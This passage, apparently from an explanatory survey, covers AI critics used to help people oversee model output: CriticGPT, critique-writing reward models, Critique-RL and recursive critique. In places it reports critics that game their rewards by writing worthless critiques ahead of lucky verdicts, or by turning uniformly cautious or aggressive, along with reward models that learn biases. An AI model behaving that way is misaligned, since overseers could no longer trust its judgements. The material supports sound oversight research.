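On irony, GPT-4o was barely better than chance at spotting its own mistakes, while another model found a third more of them. A model that takes a sarcastic tweet literally may well do so again when it reviews the label. The last column somewhat overstates how well other models do as critics, because it shows only the best of the five on each task. Lin and colleagues conclude that criticism by another model usually works best, and recommend using the most accurate model as labeller and the second most accurate as critic.

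Several differences help reconcile the success on radiology questions with *Verification Mirage*. GPT-4o only had to rank its labels, and a general bias towards "correct" does not affect a ranking. The medical models had to accept or reject each answer, so the same bias directly affected their verdicts. GPT-4o is also a far stronger model than the six that Jin and colleagues tested, and Lin and colleagues had it reason step by step before giving an estimate, which generally helped critics. Finally, people made the corrections, so a false alarm added a little reviewing time but could not spoil a correct label.

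GPT-4o could still have a blind spot for its own errors even if its self-criticism does as well as criticism by others. Suppose it would find 160 of its own 283 errors but 200 of 283 comparable errors by another model, while a weaker critic would find 160 in either set. The two critics would tie on GPT-4o's labels, even though GPT-4o was much worse at judging itself than at judging the other model. To detect this, every model would have to judge every other model's errors, as in the study of medical images, but Lin and colleagues compared critics only on labels from GPT-4o.

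## CriticGPT: a critic trained to find bugs in code

Chen and colleagues could train models to check maths because the problems came with known answers. The code people ask chatbots to write every day has no answer key. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI made one by paying people to plant bugs in ChatGPT's code and describe them. The team then used human feedback to train CriticGPT to find such bugs.

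In one example, a user wanted a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT commented that someone could defeat this check by giving another folder a similar name. A file in "/safedir_old", for instance, would pass. The flaw is easy to overlook but takes seconds to confirm. CriticGPT also criticised the function for opening files only for reading, although the user had not mentioned writing to them. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated some of the other problems in this program.

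CriticGPT and the ChatGPT models in the study started from the same GPT-4 checkpoint and differed only in their later training, so the method comes close to self-critique. But people wrote the planted bugs, so finding them does not show that a model can find its own errors. The team therefore also tested the critic on bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself.

### How raters planted the bugs

The team took questions and answers from the data OpenAI collects to train ChatGPT, keeping answers in which at least half the lines were Python. A rater edited the code in an answer to introduce a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code.

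Raters also tried each bug on an existing critic, which was supposed to miss it in at least one of three attempts. This rule filters out most bugs that the critic finds reliably and keeps most others. A bug that the critic catches 90% of the time has a 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% chance of passing, while one that it catches half the time has an 88% chance. The team did not enforce the rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. Twice during the project, the team gave raters a newer critic to test against.

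The same rater then compared four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one that was the rater's own description of the bug. The rater scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed any severe problem, and whether it contained a hallucinated flaw or a nitpick (a complaint too small to be useful). The rater also scored each critique's overall quality.

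### Why a known bug makes critiques easier to judge

Suppose a rater has to rank two critiques of a program, one claiming that a library function fails on dates before 1970 and the other that a loop skips the last item. The rater has to work out whether each claim is true and whether both critiques missed something worse. The choice is much simpler if the rater inserted the loop bug a few minutes earlier, because they already know that the second claim is true.

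McAleese and colleagues found that when two raters compared critiques of ordinary code that had received low ratings, they often disagreed about which critique was better. Raters agreed significantly more often when the code contained a planted bug and they could read a description of it. They agreed most on whether a critique mentioned the known bug, and less on whether it was thorough or contained nitpicks.

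Because the rater knows about the planted bug, critiques are also rewarded less for merely sounding convincing. A critique that invents plausible problems but misses the planted bug will usually lose to one that names it. This protection is weaker when a critique names the planted bug and adds two false ones, because the rater still has to refute those without help.

Planting bugs also ensures that the critic has something to find, whereas many ordinary answers contain no serious flaw. A critic trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, as judged by GPT-4 rather than human raters. The team suspects that disagreement among raters had produced a poor reward model. A shortage of data might also have contributed, since the token counts that McAleese and colleagues report imply about 7,300 programs with planted bugs and 5,700 unmodified ones. On those figures,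 programs with planted bugs make up 56% of the total, although the team describes them as the large majority of the training data.

### Planted bugs and natural ones

A critic trained on planted bugs learns to look for the kinds of mistake that people think of planting. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. They suggested training models to plant the bugs instead, which might produce mistakes closer to those that models make.

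Later researchers used the idea to train models that repair code. *BugPilot* (2025) compared two ways of getting a model to break a program. When told to insert a bug, the model produced bugs that lacked variety and were typically far simpler than real ones. When told to add a feature, it sometimes broke existing code by accident, and these accidental bugs were the hardest for three models to fix. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) has one agent plant bugs and another try to repair them. Each failed repair leaves the code in a new broken state, which becomes another exercise.

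Accidental bugs should also be better practice for a critic, because nobody chose them for being easy to describe. But someone still has to identify what went wrong, since a failing test shows only that a program is broken. The raters at OpenAI recorded where and why, which a critic has to learn to explain.

### Training against the rankings

The team then applied standard RLHF, training a reward model on the raters' overall rankings of the critiques and using that model's scores to train the critic.

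This training made the critic cautious. Its comments were correct more often than ChatGPT's, but its critiques could be less thorough on natural bugs, partly because ChatGPT had received far more training. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training, the critic had higher precision and recall, even on natural bugs.

To recover some of the lost thoroughness, the team added a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. Every comment in a critique follows a quotation from the program, so the procedure inserts the marker that opens a quotation. The critic then has to pick a piece of code and comment on it, even if it would otherwise have stopped.

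The search runs for four rounds. In the first, the critic writes four different critiques, and the reward model picks the best two. In each of the next three rounds, the procedure forces a new quotation at the end of both surviving critiques and has the critic continue each one in four ways. That gives eight longer critiques per round, of which the best two survive. The total number of candidates is

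4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28

made up of four from the first round and 24 from the other three. The procedure then chooses the final critique from all 28 by the highest value of

r + λh

where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of quoted passages and λ is a bonus for each passage.

Raising λ makes the procedure accept weaker comments for the sake of covering more of the program. Suppose that the best critique with two passages scores 1.0, the best with four scores 0.7 and the best with six scores −0.2. These are the totals for three values of λ, with the winner in bold:

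| Quoted passages | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **1.0** | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | **1.5** | 2.7 |
| 6 | −0.2 | 1.0 | **2.8** |

McAleese and colleagues tried four settings of λ, which gave critiques with two to five quoted passages on average. Longer critiques found more of the known bugs but also contained more hallucinated flaws and nitpicks. The team used the setting that averaged four passages for most of their tests. The developer can change λ without retraining the critic, but nobody knows which value would be best for collecting human ratings. To find out, the team would have had to collect ratings and train a model again for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

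### Critics and paid reviewers

For comparison, raters from the pool that OpenAI uses to train ChatGPT reviewed the same kind of code and wrote their own critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, but declined only 4% of them. Other raters then judged the critiques without knowing where each one came from.

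On planted bugs, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more than these reviewers did, and raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. These results are more impressive because raters had tried to choose bugs that critics would miss. However, raters had tested many of the training bugs against ChatGPT in particular. If they did the same with the test bugs, ChatGPT would look worse in comparison with CriticGPT than it should.

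McAleese and colleagues read the human reviews to see why people had missed so much. They think the main reason was that people working alone made fewer comments. Some reviewers also did not know the Python libraries involved, and some bugs were hard to find. The team thinks one could surely find people who would beat the models, but considers these reviewers representative of those who rate ChatGPT's answers.

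Training a critic specially also took far less computation than relying on a larger model would have. The team trained models of several sizes and extended the trend. They estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much computation in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, to miss as few planted bugs as CriticGPT did without the search procedure. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it applies only to planted bugs, the kind CriticGPT had practised on. The benefit would probably be smaller on natural bugs, since CriticGPT without the search could be less thorough than the ChatGPT already in use.

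The team also revisited the gap between detecting a flaw and explaining it, by training discriminators to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. In the tenth of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The team concluded that training a discriminator does not reveal all of a model's knowledge. As in the artificial tasks of 2022, the critic had an advantage, because it could list several suspicions and get credit if a rater recognised one as the planted bug, while the discriminator had to give a single verdict.

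### Two results of 63%

For natural bugs, the team used programs written by ChatGPT in which a rater had already found a clear problem. Accounts of the result seem to conflict. According to the paper's abstract, raters preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases. According to OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases.

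Both are correct, as a summary at the end of the paper shows:

| Comparison on natural bugs | First preferred | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |
| A person helped by CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |

A 69% interval extends about one standard error to either side of the estimate, so it is roughly half as wide as the 95% interval that most papers report. All three results are still at least four standard errors above 50%, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

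CriticGPT's wins over ChatGPT and over people have different causes. OpenAI attributes the win over ChatGPT partly to fewer nitpicks and hallucinated flaws. People's critiques contained far fewer of both than CriticGPT's did, but people lost because they found fewer bugs. The similar margins also suggest that raters would have liked critiques from ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, about as much as those from unaided people.

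The drop from more than 80% on planted bugs to 63% on natural ones is a reason for caution. The natural bugs were less severe and easier for people to find, which is unsurprising because a person had found each one before the test. That selection favours the human reviewers. But the natural bugs also differed from those CriticGPT had trained on, and the figures do not show how much each cause contributed to the drop.

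### What a person adds to the critic

To test CriticGPT as an aid to raters, the researchers filled in the review form with its comments before the rater began. Raters kept comments unchanged or deleted them more often than they reworded them or added their own, so their main role was to filter CriticGPT's comments.

On natural bugs, people teamed with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people alone, but not more thorough than CriticGPT's own. The teams reported fewer hallucinated flaws and nitpicks than the critic alone, but more than people alone. A developer could also reduce the critic's false claims by lowering λ, but this makes its critiques less thorough. The teams achieved a better trade-off between thoroughness and false claims than the critic did at any of its four settings.

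Raters still did not prefer the teams' critiques to CriticGPT's. Against people working alone, the teams won 60.4% of comparisons and CriticGPT won 62.8%, a difference well within the noise. Raters had instructions to favour accuracy, and the teams made fewer false claims, so one would expect the teams to do better. Perhaps the gain in accuracy was too small to affect the overall score, or raters missed some of the false claims.

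The measure of hallucinated flaws also penalises long critiques, because raters recorded whether a critique contained at least one such flaw, not the share of its claims that were false. If each comment independently has a 10% chance of being false, a critique with one comment has a 10% chance of containing a false claim, while a critique with four has a 34% chance. Some of people's advantage on this measure may therefore come from writing shorter critiques.

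Many of the false claims are also hard to refute. In one example, CriticGPT commented that a program for encrypting a message imports its encryption library under the wrong name and discards a tag used to detect tampering. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of these flaws is hallucinated. To find out which, a rater needs to know how the library is packaged and how this type of encryption works, and the team had found that reviewers sometimes lacked such knowledge. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that hallucinated flaws sometimes lead raters to make mistakes.

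### Errors in answers that raters had called flawless

The errors that matter most to a developer are those a model makes and raters overlook. Neither set of bugs covers these, because people had inserted one set and already caught the other. The team came closest to testing the critic on such errors by running it, without the search procedure, on a large sample of ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had marked "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code, so the critic was also working outside the subject it had trained on.

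When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer judged that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

The 6% is a share of all the answers in the check, while the 24% is a share of only those the critic flagged, so the critic did not necessarily quadruple the number of errors found. Suppose there are 1,000 "flawless" answers. Reviewers who re-rated all of them would downgrade about 60. If the critic flagged 250, reviewers would downgrade 24% of those, which is also 60. The critic would have saved three quarters of the reviewing without finding more errors. It would lead to more downgrades than re-rating every answer only if it flagged more than a quarter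 of them.

The reviewers had also read the critique before they decided. A critique can draw attention to a real error, but it can also make an acceptable answer look bad, and both effects raise the 24%. To separate them, the team could have had other raters judge the same flagged answers without the critiques. If those raters had also downgraded many, it would show that the critic was good at choosing which answers to recheck. An independent expert could then have established which of the remaining downgrades were justified.

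The result is more convincing as evidence that a critic can direct human attention. The team could rank the flagged answers by the reward model's score for each critique, and starting with the highest-scoring ones turned up more problems and fewer hallucinated flaws. McAleese and colleagues report finding hundreds of errors in this data, most of which would probably have stayed in the training set as examples of perfect answers.

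### Recall without a count of false alarms

Both of the team's main test sets consisted of programs with a known bug. They show how often a critic finds the bug and how often it adds a false complaint, but not how often it reports a bug in a program that works. A rater who doesn't know whether a program has a bug needs that figure too.

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) measured how often newer models flag defective and correct code. The test programs were short Python functions written by a model, of which 110 passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones and 150 passed both. The main reviewing model, GPT-5.6 Terra, flagged 10.7% of the defective functions in one reading. With eight readings, it flagged 30.0% of them at least once, but also 16.0% of the correct ones.

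At those rates, in a batch of 100 programs of which 20 are defective, the model will flag 6 of the defective programs and about 13 of the 80 correct ones, so about two thirds of its warnings will be false. This batch is harder to check than ordinary code because every defective program had already passed a set of tests.

Recall alone can give the wrong ranking of two critics. When Dong counted only problems that a model rated serious enough to block the code, GPT-5.6 Terra caught 30.0% of defective functions in eight readings and a second model caught 3.6%. When any reported problem counted, the second model caught 59.1% and Terra 34.5%, but the second model also flagged 34.0% of correct functions, compared with Terra's 19.3%. Much of the apparent difference in ability came from the models' different thresholds for blocking code.

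Training on correct programs may keep a critic from calling everything buggy. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) includes them in its training examples for this reason, and half of the programs it uses for reinforcement learning are correct. It creates bugs automatically by changing one thing in a correct program, such as a comparison or the end of a range, and keeps the 7,358 changes that made a test fail. To earn the reward for finding a bug, the model must also give an input on which the program goes wrong, and the claim is checked by running the code.

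That check needs a correct version of the program for comparison. *ExecuCritic* (2026) has a similar requirement because it trains a code critic on test results, and it would need a substitute for tests on tasks such as writing documentation. McAleese and colleagues used raters because they wanted a method that would also work for long, open-ended answers that no program can mark.

### Whether better critiques lead to better models

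The paper contains one test in which raters gave a verdict that could be checked against a known answer. Each rater saw two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, along with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to choose the correct one and could not run the code. The critiques did not help significantly.

The team thinks the test was uneven. ChatGPT rarely solved these problems, so the team had sampled many attempts to find one that worked, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique. They also used an early critic without the search procedure. Giving the critic more attempts might have changed the result, but the team did not study this in depth. The comparison test that Saunders and colleagues abandoned in 2022 was just as inconclusive, so neither project showed that a model's critiques help people make the choice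 that RLHF depends on.

The tests also used short programs, typically a few hundred tokens in a single file. McAleese and colleagues did not examine bugs spread across many lines, which are harder to point out in a comment attached to one quotation. Trębacz, one of the team, and other colleagues at OpenAI later wrote that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice" as a code reviewer.

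Most importantly, the team did not train a model on ratings made with the critic's help. The ideal experiment would train one model on assisted ratings and another on unassisted ratings, then compare the code they write. The team considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data and so to a better model. When OpenAI announced CriticGPT, it said it was beginning to build similar critics into its rating process, but gave no results. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes documents that forbid people who review the work of OpenAI's raters from using AI. Those reviewers therefore can't use their own chatbots, but the documents don't show whether OpenAI supplies some raters with a critic.

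McAleese and colleagues say their assumption might fail because a critic can remove some human biases but introduce new ones. If the new biases are consistent, they may do more harm in training than the scattered mistakes they replace. For example, CriticGPT's comments on the sample programs repeatedly suggest more error handling. If raters marked programs down each time, the reward model would learn to favour code full of extra checks, and the next model would write more of them whether or not they reduced bugs.

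## Judge models that write a critique before they score

A reward model can also use critiques, and it scores far more answers than any rater reads. Several teams have trained judge models, which score answers in a person's place, to write a critique of an answer and then use it to score the answer. No rater has to read these critiques, so they are useful here only if they make the scores more accurate.

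### Adding a critique to the score

To make an ordinary reward model, developers take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a number. The result reads a question x and an answer y and computes a score r(x, y) in a single pass, with no chance to work anything out in writing. Each training example pairs a better answer with a worse one, and training minimises

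−log σ(r(x, better) − r(x, worse))

where σ turns the difference in scores into the Bradley–Terry probability that raters pick the better answer. The loss is 0.13 if the better answer scores two points higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the better answer scores two points lower.

CLoud, the model in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024), keeps the layer that predicts text and adds the scoring layer beside it. It first samples a critique c and then computes the score r(x, y, c). The loss is the same, except that each score also depends on a critique.

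The team first trained the model to imitate critiques by a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B. They then had it write its own critiques of all the training answers and trained the scoring layer on these critiques. A second term in the loss continued to train the model to write critiques.

Because CLoud samples its critiques, it can judge the same answer several times and average the scores:

average score = (1/N) × [r(x, y, c₁) + … + r(x, y, c_N)]

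Suppose a sound answer scores 1.2, 0.9 and −0.6 with three critiques, the last of which contains a hallucinated flaw. A flawed answer scores 0.2 every time. A judge that samples one critique at random will prefer the flawed answer a third of the time. A judge that averages all three scores will choose correctly, because the sound answer's average is 0.5. Averaging cannot help if most of the critiques make the same mistake.

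### Large early gains and smaller later ones

Ankner and colleagues tested CLoud on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. A judge is right when it scores the better answer higher. CLoud was right more often than a model that outputs only a score, by 4.65 percentage points with 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points with 70 billion. The judges also picked the best of 16 answers to open-ended questions, and each pick was compared with a stronger model's answer. CLoud's picks won more of these comparisons than the score-only model's picks, by 1.84 points with 8 billion parameters and 0.89 points with 70 billion.

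The comparison favoured CLoud in one respect. Both judges were trained on Llama-3.1-405B's preferences between answers, but only CLoud was also trained on its critiques. Llama-3.1-405B also evaluated the results of the best-of-16 test, where a judge that had learned more about its preferences would do better.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, did not use a larger model. They had Llama-3.1-70B write ten critiques of each training answer, each with a score from 1 to 10, and kept only the pairs in which the preferred answer had the higher average score. The same model then either summarised the ten critiques or selected the two it ranked highest, and they trained it on the results. Training focused on writing critiques during the first pass through the data and shifted towards scoring during the second, because reward models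 tend to overfit when trained on the same pairs more than once.

With the same preference data, a one-number model scored 86.4% on RewardBench, CLoud scored 87.6%, and the new method, Critic-RM, scored 89.6% with summarised critiques and 90.5% with selected ones. The paper's reported improvement of 3.7% to 4.7% is relative to the one-number model's score and equals 3.2 to 4.1 percentage points.

Most of the improvement came from questions about safety, where the judge often has to decide whether a model was right to refuse a request. Accuracy on these rose from 83.8% to over 94%. Accuracy on reasoning rose less, from 88.0% to 88.9% or 90.6% depending on the version of Critic-RM, although one might expect a written critique to help most there. The gain carried over to new tests. On CrossEval, which includes tasks that combine skills such as coding and reasoning, the one-number model averaged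 70.1%, while the two versions of Critic-RM averaged 73.0% and 74.7%.

At DeepSeek, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, dropped the scoring layer altogether. Their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, writes down the criteria that matter for the question, critiques the answers against them and ends with a score from 1 to 10 for each. In the last stage of training, it earned a reward of 1 if it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. The team also trained several rival judges from the same 27-billion-parameter model, on the same data as far as each design allowed:

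| Judge | RewardBench | PPE, preferences | PPE, verifiable tasks | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| CLoud | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes and a filter | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

CLoud beat the one-number model by about five points in the original paper, but by 1.2 points when Yu and colleagues rebuilt it and 0.1 when Liu and colleagues did. DeepSeek-GRM did better on average, but its results varied widely between tests. On verifiable tasks, which have an objectively right answer, the one-number model beat it by 6.9 points, and 32 votes with a filter did not close the gap. A critique should be most useful on these tasks, because it can expose a definite error.

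The method adds up the scores from repeated judgements, called votes. This helps partly because whole-number scores from 1 to 10 often tie. Two answers may both score 7 in one judgement, but totals over 32 judgements can range from 32 to 320 and will rarely be equal. Going from one randomly sampled judgement to 32 raised the average from 67.9 to 71.0. However, a single judgement in which the judge always chose the most likely next token already gave an average of 69.9, so much of that rise only offset the noise from sampling.

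The last 1.8 points came from the filter, a separate model that predicts which critiques led to correct scores and discards the rest. The filter outputs only a number, so the best result in the table combines both kinds of judge.

### Whether the content of the critique matters

A judge that writes critiques has usually trained on more text than a model that outputs only a score, and it does far more computation before it scores. Either difference could make its scores more accurate even if the critique were worthless. A test of whether the critique's content helps would keep its length the same and change what it says, for instance by giving the scoring layer a critique of a different answer. Several published comparisons come close to this test.

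Ankner and colleagues trained a second version of CLoud whose scoring layer learned from the larger model's critiques instead of CLoud's own. In testing, it still scored answers using its own critiques. Accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the smaller CLoud model and 3.03 for the larger one, which left the smaller one about a point below the one-number model. Both versions wrote a critique before scoring, so extra computation cannot explain the difference. The second version had probably learned to give critiques more weight than its own deserved.

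*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) gave reward models critiques to read alongside each answer, and compared critiques by several other models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters had an accuracy of 54.5% on RewardBench's reasoning questions without critiques. Poor critiques by a small chatbot, LLaMA2-7B-Chat, lowered this to 43.1%, while critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raised it to 75.0%. A reward model with 35 billion parameters was more robust to the small chatbot's critiques, scoring 71.8% without critiques and 73.9% with them. These results show that a reward model can use another model's knowledge, but not that it can improve its scores with its own critiques.

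Yu and colleagues found that Critic-RM did poorly without the filtering. This suggests that the quality of self-written critiques matters too, but the filter also removed pairs where the model's judgment differed from the label, and some of those labels were presumably wrong. If the one-number model was trained on all the pairs, cleaner labels could explain part of Critic-RM's lead.

By contrast, DeepSeek found that CLoud gained only 0.3 points from eight votes, because its scores hardly varied even when its critiques of the same answer differed a great deal. Perhaps the critiques differed in detail but agreed on how good the answer was, or perhaps the scoring layer relied mainly on the answer and made little use of the critique. Ankner and colleagues had also found little benefit from averaging over several critiques. It raised accuracy only on reasoning questions, by at most 0.7 points,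 and for all but the shortest answers to those questions, accuracy began to fall after eight critiques.

Extra computation alone does not seem to be enough. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did worse on a sample of 300 RewardBench questions than a smaller model that the team had fine-tuned as a judge. R1 had no such training, so the result mainly shows that long reasoning does not replace learning to judge.

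A judge may also settle on a verdict early and then write a critique to defend it. Liu and colleagues deliberately created something similar. When their judge got a training question wrong on every attempt, they told it which answer was best and had it write the critique and scores again. The scores were then usually right, but the judge sometimes took shortcuts in the critique, especially on reasoning tasks. Leaving these examples out of the first stage of training lowered the average score from 68.8 to 68.0, while leaving out the examples written without a hint lowered it to 67.4. This suggests that critiques written to fit a known verdict helped, but less than the others.

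Nobody gives a judge such a hint in normal use, but the judge has read the whole answer before it writes its critique and may already favour one verdict. Putting the critique first therefore does not guarantee that the score depends on the critique.

### Right verdicts that rest on bad critiques

Training can make this worse, because rewarding a judge for correct choices also reinforces worthless critiques that are followed by a lucky guess. A judge choosing between two answers will be right half the time by guessing. Suppose 60% of its critiques are sound and always lead to the right choice, while the other 40% are worthless and leave it to guess. It will choose correctly 80% of the time, and a quarter of those correct choices will follow worthless critiques.

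Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, measured how often this happens and tried to prevent it. They had 60,000 pairs of answers labelled with the preferred one, 12,000 of which also came with a critique written by a person. Another model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned each human critique into a checklist of points that a good critique should make. The team used these to train a helper model that writes checklists for the remaining pairs and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With m points matched, u missing and e incorrect, the critique's quality is

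q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

so an incorrect point costs twice as much as a missing one. A critique that matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) ≈ 0.67. The judge earns nothing for choosing the wrong answer and 1 + λq for choosing the right one, where λ sets how much the critique counts. The helper takes no part once training is over.

The figures below are average accuracies over seven benchmarks:

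| Training of the judge | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Rewarded for the right choice | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

When Li and colleagues removed only the reward for critique quality from the larger model's training, the share of its correct choices that came with unreliable critiques rose from 17% to 26%. Average accuracy fell by about two points, so better critiques accompanied better choices. A critique counted as unreliable if GPT-5.5 judged that it shared at most half of its core arguments with the human critique. Some of these critiques may have made good points the person had missed.

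Human critiques were not enough by themselves. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate them lowered its average to 61.4%, and an earlier method that rewarded similarity to them reached 66.3%, barely more than rewarding right choices alone. The improvement seems to have come from the checklists, though Qwen3.7-Max helped to create them and may have contributed its own knowledge. The comparison also lacks a one-number model trained on the same data. It therefore shows that better critiques improve a judge that writes them, but not by how much such a judge beats one that writes no critique.

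Li and colleagues then trained a model on the judges' verdicts, a step the OpenAI teams had not taken with the verdicts of their human raters. They used a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and trained it for only 100 steps. Its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests, rose from 15.2 to 19.2 with an ordinary judge, which had been rewarded only for right choices, and to 21.4 when the EnGRICH judge was used instead. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, training with the ordinary judge lowered the score from 84.8 to 83.7, while training with the EnGRICH judge raised it to 87.1. This is direct but small-scale evidence that training with a judge that writes better critiques can produce a better model.

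### Rewarding a critic for better revisions

A developer can reward a critique for its effect instead of using a checklist. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the same model for different roles, an actor and a critic. The actor answers a maths problem, the critic judges whether the answer is right and gives advice, and the actor then revises its answer. The actor stays fixed while the critic learns from its rewards.

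The obvious reward for the critic is 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Xi and colleagues also tried subtracting the score of the original answer, so that the critic gets 1 when a wrong answer is corrected and −1 when a right answer is made wrong. A third version gives 1 when a wrong answer is corrected but only 0.2 when a right answer stays right.

The first two rewards made the critic too cautious. Its critiques turned fewer right answers into wrong ones, but were little better at getting wrong ones fixed. The third reward made it too aggressive, so its critiques got more wrong answers fixed but put more right ones at risk. Under each reward, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

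A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose 60% of the original answers are right and the critic cannot tell which. If it approves an answer, the actor leaves it alone. If it objects, the actor spoils half of the right answers and repairs 40% of the wrong ones. These are the average rewards:

| What the critic does | Reward for a right revision | Larger reward for repairs |
|---|---|---|
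| Approves everything | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Objects to everything | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Objects only to wrong answers | 0.76 | 0.28 |

Subtracting the original score lowers every figure in the middle column by 0.60 and leaves their order unchanged, which fits the finding that the first two rewards had much the same effect. The last row shows that both kinds of reward would be highest for a critic that could tell right answers from wrong. But that skill is hard to learn from whether a revision succeeds, since the result also depends on the actor. Becoming more approving or more critical of all answers is much easier, and it already raises the reward.

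Critique-RL therefore trains the critic's judgement directly. In the first stage, the critic receives a reward of 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of what the actor does next. In the second stage, it receives 1 if the actor's revision is correct, plus 0.2 if its own verdict is correct, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic.

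Xi and colleagues tested the method on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a model with 3 billion parameters:

| How the critic was trained | Right answers after revision | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | – |
| Imitating example critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Rewarded through revisions only (CTRL) | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Critique-RL | 48.6% | 82.8% |
| Critique-RL without the first stage | 47.6% | 79.7% |
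| Critique-RL without verdict training in the second stage | 47.3% | 77.7% |

Only 36.9% of the original answers were right, so a critic that called every answer wrong would have given the correct verdict 63.1% of the time. The critics trained by imitation or through revisions did only slightly better. The last two rows show that the order of the stages matters less than rewarding verdicts at some point. A critic trained without the first stage was still rewarded for its verdicts in the second, and final accuracy was only one point lower.

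Critique-RL improved the critic's advice as well as its judgement. When an outside check told the system which answers were wrong, so that the critic only had to give advice, the actor reached 53.3% with Critique-RL and 48.4% with the critic trained by imitation. Xi and colleagues also addressed Huang and colleagues' objection to earlier methods, that extra attempts might do just as well. On MATH, taking the most common answer from a number of revised attempts worked better than taking it from three times as many attempts without a critic.

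The critics helped less on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice problems. A larger actor, with 7 billion parameters, answered 63.4% of them correctly on its own, 59.5% with the critic trained by imitation and 65.8% with the one trained by Critique-RL.

The model writes its own critiques, so the method needs none from people or stronger models, but its rewards depend on knowing the right answers to the training problems. For open-ended questions, developers usually have to use raters' preferences instead, as Li and colleagues did. If the raters missed a flaw and preferred the flawed answer, a judge that points out the flaw and picks the other answer gets no reward, however good its critique.

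## Critiques of critiques

A rater who cannot judge an answer may be no better at judging a critique of it, as with CriticGPT's comments on the encryption program. One remedy is to have a second critic review the critique, so that the rater only has to judge the review. If that is still too hard, a third critic can review the review.

This works only if each level is easier to judge than the one below. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) argue that it is in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. (This is a different team from Wen, Zhong and colleagues, who studied misled raters.) They reason that a critique is a piece of writing, so if judging writing is easier than producing it, judging a critique should be easier than producing one, and the same should hold at every higher level. They compare this to a manager assessing subordinates' reports without going through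 every detail. With a long proof, they say, the critique has already picked out the key steps.

The argument is incomplete because the rater still has to judge the answer. Even if a critique is wrong, the answer may have a flaw that neither critic mentioned.

### One question at three levels

Wen and colleagues' instructions to raters include a question about a passage on traditional crafts. It asks which of four items does not show why these crafts are worth passing on. Option A is using ploughs, harrows and hoes, and option B is making medical pottery and bamboo utensils.

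One answer was A, on the grounds that the passage is about using these tools, not about craft. A critique objected that the sentence quoted in the answer also says such tools bear the marks of handicraft, so A does show the value of the crafts. According to the critique, the right option was B, because the passage mentions household pottery but not medical pottery. A reply to the critique argued that "marks of handicraft" need not refer to traditional crafts, so the case against A was weak. But the pottery mismatch was real and was enough to settle on B.

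The reply separates the strong half of the critique from the weak half, so a rater only has to look up what the passage says about pottery. But a rater who can read the passage could easily have checked both halves. A reply to the critique would be more useful on a question where the rater could not check the critique alone.

### People reviewing people

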